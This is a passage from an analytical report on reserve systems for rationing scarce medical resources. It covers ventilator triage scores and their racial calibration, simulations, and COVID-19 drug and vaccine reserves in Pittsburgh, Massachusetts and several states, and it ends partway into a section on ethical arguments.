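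## Lives saved under reserves and under a single list

A reserve reduces the expected number of lives saved when it gives a ventilator to a patient with a lower chance of survival than the patient who would have received it under a single list. A hospital could calculate this reduction exactly if it knew every patient's chance of survival. In practice, it has to rely on scores that predict survival only roughly, and somewhat differently for Black and White patients.

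### Four meanings of efficiency

An allocation can be efficient in at least four senses. The weakest is what Pathak and colleagues call non-wastefulness, which means that no ventilator sits idle while an eligible patient waits. An allocation is efficient in a stronger sense if the hospital treats as many patients as its eligibility rules allow. Aziz and Brandl aim for this. So does Yang in *Maximize the Efficiency of Healthcare Matching*, measuring efficiency only by the number of patients treated.

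These two are equivalent under soft reserves, but under hard reserves a hospital can meet the first without meeting the second, as in the earlier example of patients M, N, X and Y.

The third sense is saving the most lives, meaning the largest expected number of survivors. In a single allocation limited only by eligibility, this also means treating the most patients. If the hospital could treat one more patient, it could do so without taking a ventilator from anybody, by changing which categories the ventilators count against, and that patient would add to the expected number of survivors. But treating the most patients doesn't always save the most lives, because any six patients fill six ventilators and some groups of six are much more likely to survive than others.

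Over a whole surge, treating the most patients can conflict with saving the most lives. Suppose a ventilator is free for 20 days. One patient would need it the whole time and has a 90 per cent chance of survival. Two others would each need it for 10 days and have a 40 per cent chance. Treating the two saves 0.8 lives on average, and treating the one saves 0.9.

The fourth sense is saving the most life-years. In the earlier example, a woman of 45 has a SOFA score of 11, and a man of 70 with heart disease has a score of 5. Suppose she has a 40 per cent chance of survival and would live another 35 years if she survives, while he has an 88 per cent chance and would live another 10. On average, treating him saves more lives (0.88 against 0.40), but treating her saves more life-years (14 against 8.8).

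### The cost of a reserve in expected survivors

Let p_i be patient i's chance of surviving with a ventilator, and assume that nobody survives without one. Let L be the set of patients whom the hospital would treat under a single list, and R the set it treats under the reserve. Then

cost = Σ_{i ∈ L∖R} p_i − Σ_{i ∈ R∖L} p_i

The first sum covers the patients whom the reserve displaces, and the second covers those who get ventilators instead. Patients who get a ventilator either way appear in neither sum. If some patients might survive without a ventilator, p_i should be the amount by which a ventilator raises patient i's chance of survival.

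Suppose the ten patients in the six-ventilator example have these chances:

| P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 | P8 | P9 | P10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Under a single list, P1 to P6 receive ventilators, and their chances add up to 4.65 expected survivors. Filling the two-unit reserve for health workers first selects the same six patients, so the expected number of survivors stays the same. Filling it last replaces P5 and P6, whose chances add up to 1.35, with P8 and P9, whose chances add up to 0.90. This lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.45, or about nine extra deaths in every twenty such allocations.

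| Rule | Patients treated | Health workers treated | Expected survivors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single list | P1 to P6 | 2 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Reserve of two, filled first | P1 to P6 | 2 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Reserve of two, filled after two or three of the unreserved units | P1 to P5, P8 | 3 | 4.50 | 0.15 |
| Reserve of two, filled last | P1 to P4, P8, P9 | 4 | 4.20 | 0.45 |
| Four units by the list, then two by lottery | P1 to P4 and two others | 2 to 4 | 4.35 | 0.30 |
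| Lottery for all six units | Any six | 0 to 4 | 3.87 | 0.78 |

A minimum guarantee leaves expected lives saved unchanged only when the group would have reached the minimum anyway. If the health workers were P7 to P10, a reserve of two would give ventilators to P7 and P8 instead of P5 and P6 in either order, lowering expected lives saved by 0.25. A hard reserve can cause a larger loss without helping anyone. In the earlier case with P2 as the only health worker, the idle ventilator lowers expected lives saved by 0.65, which is P6's chance of survival.

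Treating a third health worker reduces the expected number of survivors by 0.15, and treating a fourth reduces it by another 0.30, because each additional health worker is sicker than the last and displaces a patient with a better chance of survival. The hospital can treat four health workers with the smallest loss by choosing the four with the best chances and giving the other ventilators to the remaining patients with the best chances. Filling the reserve last produces this allocation.

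The same holds for any single preferential category with enough beneficiaries, as long as the baseline order ranks patients correctly by survival. Whether the category is processed first or last, no other allocation that treats at least as many of its beneficiaries saves more lives. The number of beneficiaries treated therefore determines how many expected survivors are lost. A committee could start from a table like the one above to decide how many expected survivors it would give up for each additional health worker treated.

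A reserve that saves fewer lives can still save more life-years. If P5 and P6 would live another 10 years after recovering, and P8 and P9 another 30, the reserve filled last would lose 13.5 expected life-years from the first pair and gain 27 from the second. This could happen with a reserve for health workers, who are mostly of working age, while many ventilator patients are not.

When there are several categories, or when a treatment helps some groups more than others, the best allocation is harder to find and requires a computer search. According to Yang, the economist Aram Grigoryan took this approach in *Effective, Fair and Equitable Pandemic Rationing* (2021). Grigoryan added a measure of match quality to the model of Pathak and colleagues, so that vaccines go to the groups in which they work best, as far as the priority goals allow. The method draws on minimum-cost flow, a standard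 technique for sending units through a network so that the total weight of the links used is as small as possible. For ventilators, the network could link each patient to the categories she is eligible for, and the weight of each link could be her chance of dying despite treatment.

Such a calculation needs more information than sequential matching does. A triage officer only has to know that P5 ranks above P8, while an optimiser has to know how much their chances differ.

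### How well triage scores predict survival

*Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (Wunsch, Hill and colleagues, 2020) tested two well-known American guidelines on 40,439 intensive-care admissions in which the patient received a ventilator, at 208 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, before COVID-19. One guideline was New York's, and the other was the original 2020 version of White and Lo's, which adds points for serious long-term illness to points for the SOFA score and leaves out age. Since every patient had received a ventilator, the researchers could see who survived to leave hospital.

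| Priority tier | New York: share of admissions | New York: survived | White and Lo: share of admissions | White and Lo: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 77.1% | 82.8% | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| Intermediate | 14.0% | 66.8% | 14.4% | 67.0% |
| Lowest | 8.9% | 38.6% | 4.3% | 56.2% |

Both guidelines put patients in roughly the right order, but many of those ranked lowest left the hospital alive, including more than 1,300 in New York's lowest tier.

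The table also gives a rough idea of how many fewer patients might survive under a reserve. If the reserve moved ten ventilators from average patients in New York's highest tier to average patients in the intermediate tier, the expected number of survivors would fall by about 1.6. Moving them to the lowest tier would reduce it by about 4.4. Under White and Lo's tiers, the same moves would reduce it by 1.2 and 2.3. The loss would probably be smaller in a real reserve, because the officer would give the ventilators to the members of the group with the best prospects rather than to average ones.

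The guidelines seldom placed the same patients in the lowest tier. New York's placed 3,612 admissions there and White and Lo's placed 1,738, but only 655 were in both groups. The kappa statistic was 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 40 per cent of the admissions in New York's lowest tier were in White and Lo's highest, and a third of those in White and Lo's lowest tier were in New York's highest.

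Part of the disagreement is deliberate. White and Lo wanted to count survival after discharge, which these records don't show, so the higher survival in their lowest tier doesn't prove that their guideline failed. But because the guidelines disagree, there is no single list to measure a reserve against, and a patient whom a reserve moves up from the bottom of one state's list might have been near the top of another's.

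When staff record the score also matters. Wunsch and colleagues first used the earliest measurements from a patient's first day in intensive care, then the worst from the same day. The score changed for 60 per cent of admissions, and by two or more points for nearly a fifth. Using the worst measurements raised the share in New York's lowest tier from 8.9 to 11.3 per cent.

SOFA seems to have predicted death less well in patients with COVID-19. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (2024) reports that age alone predicted death better than SOFA among hospital patients with the disease, including those in intensive care. In a comparison group from before the pandemic, SOFA predicted death better than age. Many guidelines took a score of 6 or more as a sign of poor prospects, but only 33 per cent of the COVID-19 patients with such scores died.

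These errors matter because the number of lives lost depends on patients' real chances of survival, not their estimated ones. If the score understates the chances of P8 and P9 by 0.20 each, their real chances are 0.70 and 0.60, and filling the reserve last reduces expected survivors by 0.05 instead of 0.45. If the score overstates their chances by the same amount, the reduction is 0.85. Errors unrelated to group membership partly cancel out over many patients, but an error that affects most of a group's members does not.

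### Whether SOFA overestimates deaths among Black patients

A score may fail to separate patients who will die from those who will live (poor discrimination), or it may separate them but get their level of risk wrong (poor calibration). Overstating everyone's risk equally doesn't change the ranking, but if a score overstates risk more for one group than for others, that group's members rank too low.

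The main study of this problem in triage is *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, in which Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) analysed 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 hospitals. Pathak and colleagues describe its findings but credit them to a 2020 ethics article by Wasserman, Persad and Millum. They also say the study covered 208 hospitals, but that is the number in the full database, which Wunsch and colleagues also used.

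Black and White patients had almost the same distribution of SOFA scores, but Black patients were slightly more likely to survive at a given score. Among patients with scores from 0 to 5, the top tier of a widely copied Pennsylvania protocol, 2.7 per cent of Black patients died, compared with 3.8 per cent of White patients. The gap was also 1.1 percentage points in the top tiers of the New York and Maryland protocols.

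Kidney scores were one source of the difference. SOFA scores kidney function partly by creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and Black patients have higher levels on average than White patients with equal kidney function. The score for blood clotting was wrong in the opposite direction. The overall difference remained after adjustment for age, other illnesses and the reason for admission.

Miller and colleagues also estimated how many Black patients the score puts in too low a tier. They raised the SOFA limit for Black patients by two points, at which level those who qualified for treatment had the same adjusted odds of death as the White patients who qualified. In a severe shortage, with treatment only for the top tier, the change would have made another 2,601 Black patient stays eligible under Pennsylvania's tiers, or 15.6 per cent of the total. Under New York's tiers the figure was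 9 per cent.

This probably overstates the number of patients whom the score misranks. The method equalizes average risks within the treated group, but a hospital that wants to save the most lives has to compare the patients near the limit. The study's counts allow a rough comparison. The 2,601 stays were those of Black patients with scores of 6 or 7, and 9.4 per cent ended in death. The rate was 11.1 per cent for White patients with the same scores and 3.8 per cent for White patients in the top tier. Treating the Black patients before White patients with the same scores would therefore save lives, but treating them instead of average White patients from the top tier would lead to more deaths.

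*Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) found a similar bias among patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. In a simulation, SOFA wrongly kept 9.4 per cent of all Black patients out of the highest priority group. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the bias. A second score, based on laboratory results, was better calibrated than SOFA but erred in the same directions.

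In *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (2021), SOFA and two other scores overpredicted deaths in every ethnic group, and by notably more for Black and Hispanic patients. All three scores were more accurate for the sickest patients. The study is not fully independent evidence for the finding of Miller and colleagues, because some of the patients came from the same database.

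Studies of COVID-19 patients disagree more. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (2021) covers 2,320 patients at five hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Black patients were more likely than White patients to have a SOFA score of 6 or more, but Hispanic patients were not. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (2021) also reports higher scores among Black patients, but no significant difference in deaths. This pattern would be expected if the score overstated Black patients' risk.

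During one regional surge, hospitals scored 498 intensive-care patients in case they had to ration care. Black patients were nearly twice as likely as all other patients to be in the lowest priority group, according to *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (2022).

By contrast, *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021) found no significant link between race and priority score among 1,127 patients at two hospitals. Miller and colleagues reply that comparing priority scores alone can't settle the question, because groups with equal scores may have different chances of survival. The same objection applies to studies in which Black patients have higher scores, since those patients may really be sicker.

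The evidence that SOFA overstates Black patients' risk is fairly strong for the years before COVID-19, but the error is small compared with the differences between tiers. At scores of 6 and 7, it is less than two percentage points of survival. A reserve that happened to favour Black patients over White patients with equal scores would save slightly more lives than would be predicted from the scores, but it would still lead to more deaths if it reached far down the list. Correcting the score addresses the error more directly. A reserve can also address the higher rates of illness in some communities, which even a perfectly fair score would not account for, as Miller and colleagues point out.

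### Simulations of whole protocols

In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) compared six rules for allocating ventilators. They used 3,707 admissions to a hospital system in Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021, about a third of them with COVID-19. The computer repeatedly drew 20 patients and paired them at random. In the main test, each pair had one ventilator. The higher-ranked patient received it, and the researchers assumed that the other died. They repeated the whole process 1,000 times for each rule.

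With no shortage, 73 per cent of the patients survived. With half as many ventilators as patients, a lottery saved 363 of every 1,000 patients. The table shows how many more lives and life-years the other rules saved per 1,000 patients than the lottery did.

| Rule | Lives, all patients | Life-years, all patients | Lives, Black patients | Lives, Hispanic patients | Lives, White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
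| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 3,419 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado 2020 (SOFA, other illnesses and age) | 26.3 | 2,681 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| SOFA score alone | 16.6 | 842 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York's SOFA tiers | 13.1 | 409 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland 2021 (SOFA tiers and severe illness) | 8.5 | 423 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

Ranking by age saved the most lives and the most life-years. Herington and colleagues conclude that the two aims may not conflict in practice, at least in the choice between whole protocols. They can still conflict in the choice between individual patients, as with the woman of 45 and the man of 70.

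Black and Hispanic patients gained most from the rules that used age, largely because they were younger on average. New York's rule gave Black, Hispanic and White patients similar gains, but Black and Hispanic patients gained much less than they did under the rules that used age. Herington and colleagues call this levelling down, which means making groups more equal by holding some back without much benefit to the others. That description is a little too strong, since New York's rule saved about nine more White patients per 1,000 than the age rule did. Herington and colleagues also warn that the results for race may reflect which patients went to this hospital system rather than its local competitor.

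The results give some idea of how many lives a reserve might lose, although none of the six rules is a reserve system. Ranking by SOFA saved 16.6 more lives per 1,000 patients than a lottery. If the hospital had tossed a coin for a fifth of the pairs and used SOFA for the rest, it would have lost a fifth of that gain, or about 3.3 lives per 1,000 patients. A reserve of similar size might lose about as many lives if its members were no sicker than other patients, and more if they were sicker.

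New York's broad tiers saved 3.5 fewer lives per 1,000 than the full SOFA score, because patients in the same tier had equal priority even when their scores differed. A state that accepts such tiers for simplicity or fairness therefore already gives up about as many lives as it would with a modest reserve.

This estimate may be too low, because picking the better patient from each pair selects less strictly than picking the best ten of twenty. The simulation also leaves out withdrawals and how long patients need their ventilators. The severity of the shortage matters a lot too. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, even the age rule saved only about five more lives per 1,000 than a lottery, so departing from the best ranking would save only slightly fewer lives.

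The main alternative to reserves is to adjust patients' points. Walsh and colleagues have simulated eight rules, and their results should show more about this approach once they are published. Their version of the Pennsylvania protocol takes one point off a patient's total for living in a deprived area and another for essential work. The California protocol exempts critical-care workers from triage for three days, then takes four points off their totals for the next three days and two points after that. The researchers ran each rule 10,000 times on the same surge, with daily decisions and withdrawals. They also tested what happens if some patients survive after losing a ventilator.

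Machine-learned scores have had even less testing alongside reserves. Herington and colleagues mention a 2021 study in which Kim and colleagues trained a model to decide which COVID-19 patients should get critical-care beds, but did not compare it with existing protocols. The decision trees and neural networks described earlier also allocate ventilators without reserves. A more accurate score would save more lives under a single list. It would also usually increase the number of lives lost by adding a reserve, because the patients the reserve displaces would more often be ones who would have survived.

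No published simulation appears to have tested a ventilator reserve on patient records. The data that Walsh and colleagues collected would suit one, since they include each patient's address, daily SOFA scores and, for some protocols, occupation. Researchers could simulate the same surge under a single list, a reserve filled first and a reserve filled last, and count the deaths under each.

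## Reserve systems used for COVID-19 drugs and vaccines

The closest thing to a field test of ventilator reserves is the rationing of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines. Two large hospital systems used a reserve or a closely related lottery for drugs, and by May 2021 more than a dozen US states and localities had used reserves for vaccines. The economists who proposed ventilator reserves helped design several of these allocation systems, and three of them, Pathak, Sönmez and Ünver, co-wrote the main reports on both hospital systems.

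### The Pittsburgh remdesivir lottery

In May 2020, US regulators authorised emergency use of remdesivir, an antiviral drug for hospital patients with COVID-19, but there was not enough of it. *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation* covers 33 states that published their methods for dividing the drug among hospitals. Some states gave it to hospitals that requested it, or to those that requested it first. Others divided it according to the number of COVID-19 patients in each hospital.

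The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) shared its first supply, which was meant for a single academic hospital, among 21 hospitals in western Pennsylvania and held one lottery a day for all of them. White, McCreary and colleagues (2022) describe the results in *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics*. They believe the lottery was the first weighted lottery for a scarce treatment in clinical medicine.

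The rules come from the University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020). The allocation team first divides the number of available courses by the number of patients it expects to qualify before the next shipment. This gives the baseline chance, b. Patient i's own chance is then

p_i = b × (1 + 0.25 D_i + 0.25 E_i − 0.5 T_i)

where D_i is 1 if she lives in one of the most deprived three-tenths of areas, E_i is 1 if she is an essential worker, and T_i is 1 if she will probably die within a year from another, end-stage illness. Each is otherwise 0. Essential workers include bus drivers, farm workers and grocery clerks as well as nurses. The state did not allow hospitals to consider race.

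UPMC changed the weights over time. When evidence emerged that remdesivir helped patients less if they were already on ventilators or artificial lungs, UPMC halved those patients' chances of receiving it too. It also raised pregnant patients' chances starting in June 2020, according to slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2024).

Each morning, the team started with an automated list of newly admitted patients who had tested positive. A team member phoned each patient's doctor to confirm that the patient qualified and to ask about the patient's job and prognosis. Staff then drew a random number from 1 to 100. In an example from White, McCreary and colleagues, the patient is a nurse's aide from a very deprived area. Two increases raise his chance from the baseline of 50 per cent to 75 per cent, so he gets the drug if the number is 75 or lower. Each patient had only one draw. Under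 the model policy, families could appeal if they thought the team had a fact wrong, such as the patient's address, but not because they objected to the weights.

During the 24-day shortage, 93 patients qualified, and the team allocated all 55 courses it had. Pathak and colleagues later reported that more than 300 patients went through the procedure. The table compares each group's average chance of receiving a course with the chance it would have had in an unweighted lottery.

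| Group | Weight | Chance without weights | Chance with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential workers | +25% | 47% | 60% |
| Residents of deprived areas | +25% | 48% | 57% |
| Expected to die within a year | −50% | 42% | 26% |
| On a ventilator or artificial lung | −50% | 70% | 57% |

The last group lost less than half its chance, probably because the weight applied for only part of the period.

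These changes follow almost directly from the formula, so they mainly confirm that staff applied it. The draws involved too few people to show much. Essential workers had 1.73 times the odds of other patients of getting the drug, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.59 to 5.12. White, McCreary and colleagues did not report whether patients recovered.

The team allocated remdesivir to 61 per cent of Black patients and 59 per cent of White patients. White, McCreary and colleagues contrast this with racial gaps in access to COVID-19 drugs elsewhere, but they doubt that equal access is enough when the disease has hit one group harder. The weights could not have raised Black patients' access much further. About 68 per cent of the Black patients lived in deprived areas, compared with 33 per cent of the White patients, but a larger share of the Black patients also had a poor prognosis. Given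 the reported shares, the weights together would raise the average Black patient's chance by about a tenth relative to the average White patient's. With 28 Black patients, that is fewer than two extra courses of the drug.

The formula is also flawed because it raises some patients' chances without lowering the baseline, so the team can expect to promise more courses than it has unless enough patients have a poor prognosis. With UPMC's mix of patients, the average chance was about 8 per cent above the baseline. The team had also deliberately set the baseline slightly high so that no drug would go unused. The supply ran out three days before the shortage ended, and patients who qualified in those days had no chance of receiving it.

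### How a weighted lottery compares with a reserve

Pathak and colleagues count the Pittsburgh lottery as a reserve system, although nobody set aside courses for any group. The model policy allows hospitals to use either method, and on average the two can give the same result. Let s be a group's share of the patients and w the increase in its members' chances. If the hospital lowers the baseline so that it promises exactly what it has, the group's expected share of the courses is s(1 + w)/(1 + sw). Under an over-and-above reserve of size ρ, with a plain lottery in each category, the group gets s(1 − ρ) + ρ. The two are equal when

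ρ = sw / (1 + sw)

About 45 per cent of UPMC's patients lived in deprived areas, so the 25 per cent increase helped them about as much as a 10 per cent reserve.

The lottery and the reserve give different results when the number of patients from the group changes. If only 5 per cent of patients come from deprived areas, the lottery still raises each one's chance by a quarter relative to everyone else's, whereas a 10 per cent reserve would make their chance more than three times as high as other patients'. A lottery therefore suits a committee that wants to set how much better one person's chance is than another's, and a reserve suits one that wants to set how much of the supply a group gets. The reserve guarantees the group a set amount, while the lottery could, by chance, leave it with very little.

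UPMC later used lotteries for other drugs. White, in *Mitigating Inequities with a Weighted Lottery to Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Medications*, describes a daily draw for antibody treatment at 19 infusion sites. He adds that a lottery also works as a natural experiment, because chance decides which of two similar patients gets the drug and doctors can compare them to learn whether it works. Between December 2021 and February 2022, UPMC drew names for Evusheld, a preventive antibody treatment for people with weak immune systems. McCreary, Essien and colleagues (2023) report that 10,834 people qualified when there were 450 doses. People from the most deprived areas were entered twice (UPMC, 2023). If they made up a sixth of those who qualified, the second entry would raise their expected share of the doses from 17 to 29 per cent.

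The Pennsylvania Department of Health also recommended a weighted lottery to hospitals across the state.

### The Massachusetts antibody reserve

Massachusetts used an actual reserve system, which set aside a fixed share of the supply and specified the order of the categories. In November 2020 US regulators authorised monoclonal antibodies for people who had mild or moderate COVID-19 and were at high risk of becoming seriously ill. Patients stayed at home but had to come in for an infusion within ten days of their first symptoms. State officials worried that people with good access to doctors would get most of the appointments.

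The state told hospitals to allocate 80 per cent of the doses first, to all eligible patients, and then to give residents of hard-hit areas priority for the other 20 per cent. An area counted as hard-hit if it was in the more vulnerable half on the Social Vulnerability Index or if its town was in the top quarter for infections. Planners chose 20 per cent so that the more vulnerable half of areas would receive about 60 per cent of the doses, matching their share of the state's cases. They assumed that these areas would account for half of the patients referred for treatment, and so would receive half of the open doses (40 per cent of the total) and all of the reserved ones (20 per cent). Planners rarely derive the size of a reserve from a stated goal and take the order of the categories into account.

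Rubin, Dryden-Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *A novel approach to equitable distribution of scarce therapeutics*, describe how Mass General Brigham, a large hospital system, allocated the treatment. It initially limited eligibility to people who were at least 65 or severely obese, and required an infusion within four days of a positive test. When more patients qualified than the next day's appointments could serve, staff gave each one a lottery number and filled the open appointments in lottery order. They then filled the reserved appointments, first with people from the most vulnerable quarter of postcodes and next with people from towns with many infections. The reserve was soft, so any reserved appointments left over went to the next patients by lottery number.

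Most of the difficulty came after the lottery. Doctors or the computer system had referred 1,962 patients, and 1,309 of them entered the lottery. Staff phoned 480 of those entrants, including some from the waiting list. Of these, 132 declined, 61 could not be reached, and 52 were no longer eligible because they had no symptoms or had become too ill. Only 191 received the infusion.

Rubin and colleagues then estimated what a lottery without a reserve would have done for the patients who lived in Massachusetts.

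| | Share from the most vulnerable quarter, with the reserve | Estimated share without it |
|---|---|---|
| Offered the treatment | 27.0% (120 patients) | 19.8% (88) |
| Infused | 25.3% (46 patients) | 17.6% (32) |

The reserve therefore led to about 32 more offers to vulnerable patients and 14 more infusions, a smaller effect than the design would suggest. Vulnerable patients made up about 20 per cent of those referred, so they should have had 20 per cent of the open appointments and all the reserved ones, or about 36 per cent overall. Patients from towns with many infections could also take reserved appointments, which may explain part of the gap. Rubin and colleagues don't give results for the more vulnerable half of areas, so it is unclear how close the hospital came to the state's goal of 60 per cent.

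Vulnerable patients made up 31.7 per cent of those who declined an offer, a larger share than they made up of those who received one. Makhoul and Drolet (2021), in *Reserve System Implementation During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, suggest possible reasons, including lack of transport or paid sick leave, distrust of the health system and doubts about a new drug. They also argue that an offer has some value even to a patient who declines it, because she may feel that the system has protected her, but this is hard to accept if she declined because she had no way to get there.

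At first the hospital's computer system referred everyone who seemed to qualify, so that access would not depend on having an attentive doctor. But staff spent a lot of time phoning people who didn't want the drug. The hospital then gave priority to patients whose own doctors had already discussed it with them, and eventually accepted only those patients. This filled appointments more reliably, but it brought back the risk that well-connected patients would be referred more often, and a reserve cannot help patients who are never referred.

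The hospital also found it hard to decide whether a patient who lost the lottery one day should be entered again the next. Entering patients several times would favor those who got their test results early, but entering them only once could leave appointments empty on quiet days. On many days there were enough appointments for everyone, so no lottery was needed.

Other hospitals in the state worked under the same rules. *Breaking Barriers* covers one where demand also exceeded supply.

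### Vaccine reserves

Vaccine reserves usually gave extra doses to certain places. From December 2020, the federal government sent each state doses in proportion to its population, and the state divided them among counties, towns or clinics. Local staff then followed the ordinary order of priority, such as health workers first and older people next.

The idea spread through the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which two federal health agencies had asked for advice on fair allocation. When its committee published a draft framework in September 2020, the bioethicist Harald Schmidt asked how the draft would give priority to hard-hit communities. He and the economists had already written a paper showing how to add a reserve to a tiered vaccine plan. The committee's final framework, published in October, recommended the 10 per cent reserve for the most vulnerable quarter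 of each state. If that quarter holds a quarter of the people and the remaining doses follow population, its residents get 10 per cent of the supply from the reserve and 22.5 per cent from the remaining doses, or 32.5 per cent in total. Each of them is about 1.4 times as likely as other residents to get an early dose.

Pathak and colleagues list the plans that states announced over the next few months. These are four of them.

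| State | Announced | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | October 2020 | 10% for vulnerable areas, 5% in equal parts to all 95 counties, 85% by population |
| Massachusetts | December 2020 | 20% over-and-above reserve for hard-hit communities |
| Connecticut | February 2021 | 10% over-and-above reserve for vulnerable communities, later a 25% minimum guarantee |
| California | March 2021 | 40% for the most disadvantaged quarter of communities, 20% for each other quarter |

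Tennessee was the first state to adopt a reserve system for COVID-19 vaccines. It divided some of its doses equally among counties, which favoured small counties. In December it cut the reserve for vulnerable areas to 5 per cent, one of several changes it made because the vaccines needed different kinds of storage.

In California, each community belongs to exactly one quarter, so the order of those four categories makes no difference. If the quarters have equal populations, the plan gives the most disadvantaged one as many doses as a 20 per cent over-and-above reserve would. California also split each quarter's doses between people who qualified by age and those who qualified by work. In their table, Pathak and colleagues report this split as 70 per cent for age and 30 per cent for work, as in their 2022 paper, but they reverse the figures in the accompanying text, probably by mistake. They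 also date Connecticut's 25 per cent guarantee to February 2021 in the text but March in the table.

Connecticut's higher percentage did not necessarily give its vulnerable communities more vaccine. If they made up a quarter of the population and would have received a quarter of any open doses, a 10 per cent over-and-above reserve would give them 32.5 per cent of the supply, while a 25 per cent minimum guarantee would give them only 25 per cent. But if they would have received just 15 per cent of the open doses, perhaps because they had fewer clinics, the over-and-above reserve would give them 23.5 per cent and the guarantee 25 per cent. The guarantee is better for a group that would otherwise receive much less than its share of the population.

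Pathak, Persad and colleagues warn of three common faults in reserve design. A plan may omit the order of the categories, fail to specify which category serves people who qualify for several, or set a minimum for a group that would have reached it anyway. They present these as general risks and don't attribute them to particular states.

The plan that Washington, DC, announced in March 2021 shows why the first two matter. It set aside 20 per cent of doses for people aged 65 and over in priority postcodes and another 20 per cent for people of that age in any postcode, with similar pairs for people with medical conditions and for certain workers. Pathak, Persad and colleagues list these shares without an order. Suppose each of the first two categories has 20 doses. The applicants are 100 older people from priority postcodes and 100 from elsewhere, and both groups have equally good lottery numbers.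 If the city fills the category for any postcode first, people from priority postcodes get 10 of its doses and then all 20 of their own, for a total of 30. If it fills their own category first, those doses go to the 20 of them with the best numbers. The rest have worse numbers than the best 20 applicants from elsewhere, who get all the doses in the other category, so people from priority postcodes get only 20.

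Some places gave priority by race. Vermont opened vaccination early to Black adults and members of other minorities in April 2021, which caused an uproar. The health districts of Richmond and Henrico, in Virginia, divided doses among four groups, including people over 65 and frontline workers, and counted race and ethnicity as one factor in ranking people within three of the groups. Pathak, Persad and colleagues suggest that a reserve could limit such a preference to part of the supply, but it would still have to satisfy the law on racial classifications.

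Sending extra doses to a place also doesn't guarantee that its residents get them. People from elsewhere may book the appointments, and residents may not want the vaccine or may be unable to take time off work. As supply grew in 2021, these obstacles mattered more than how doses were divided, and Pathak and colleagues accept that reserves could do little about them.

### Whether anyone has adopted a reserve for ventilators

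No government or hospital appears to have used a reserve system to allocate ventilators. Pathak and colleagues' 2023 list of notable reserve systems includes systems for vaccines, antibodies and remdesivir but none for ventilators, though they would have had good reason to include one.

Pittsburgh and Massachusetts, the early leaders in allocating COVID-19 drugs, both kept a single priority list for ventilators. Pittsburgh's ventilator policy ranks patients by points and uses age, and possibly essential work, only to break ties. Massachusetts removed a vague preference for health workers from its ventilator guidance in October 2020, weeks before it recommended a reserve for antibody treatments.

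Oregon has come closest. The state published crisis care guidance in 2018 but stopped relying on it in September 2020 after critics raised serious concerns, according to a timeline from the Oregon Health Authority (2024). It issued principles on health equity that December and an interim tool for hospitals in January 2022. An advisory committee then met from May 2022 to June 2023 to recommend a replacement.

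In May 2023 the authority asked for public comments on the committee's preliminary framework. The committee was considering six triage criteria, alone or in combination, and recommended a categorized priority system (another name for a reserve system) for combining them. It thought hospitals could easily adopt one because others had already done so for vaccines, tests and treatments, and free software was available. Pathak and his co-authors had written that software.

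The committee could only advise the authority, which published its own draft in August 2024 and changed it after taking public comments, as it explains in its *Public Input Summary*. Oregon's advisers favoured a reserve for crisis care, but it is unclear whether the final version, released in 2025, kept their recommendation.

### What carries over to ventilators

The administrative lessons are the most applicable to ventilator rationing. In Pittsburgh, a small central team used an address and a short phone call to work out which group each patient belonged to, and did this for 21 hospitals every day of the shortage. A regional team could do the same for ventilator patients, so bedside doctors would not have to choose between patients. Refusals would also matter less. Most of the people Mass General Brigham phoned never had an infusion, but a patient who needs a ventilator is already in the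 hospital and usually wants treatment.

The timing of these systems does not suit ventilator rationing. Pittsburgh could wait for the daily draw, and Massachusetts filled the next day's appointments from a pool of patients, but a patient in respiratory failure may die before the next draw.

Pittsburgh's method seems to suit emergencies in one respect. Each patient had a separate draw against a fixed chance, so staff did not need to compare patients and could in principle have drawn a number as soon as somebody arrived. But the method requires staff to turn some patients away while the drug is still in stock. This makes sense for remdesivir, because a course that one patient doesn't get will treat somebody else the next week. A ventilator left idle for a week helps nobody during that time, and the patient who lost the draw has probably died.

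Neither programme offers any evidence on withdrawing treatment from one patient for the sake of another, because doses are used up.

The largest difference from ventilator rationing concerns survival. Mass General Brigham chose by lottery among patients who all met the same medical criteria, so moving an appointment from one patient to another had no obvious effect on the number of deaths. Pittsburgh took prognosis into account only through two broad reductions. Neither programme could therefore be used to measure how far a ventilator reserve can reduce the expected number of survivors.

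## Arguments for and against dividing the supply

No hospital appears to have allocated ventilators through a reserve, so the case for doing so still rests mainly on ethical argument. *Categorized Priority Systems* (Sönmez, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) made that case to doctors. Its co-authors included Govind Persad, Douglas White and Robert Truog, who came from medicine, law and bioethics. Truog had helped develop the Massachusetts guidance, and White was the first author of the point table that a reserve would replace.

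Their argument has four steps:

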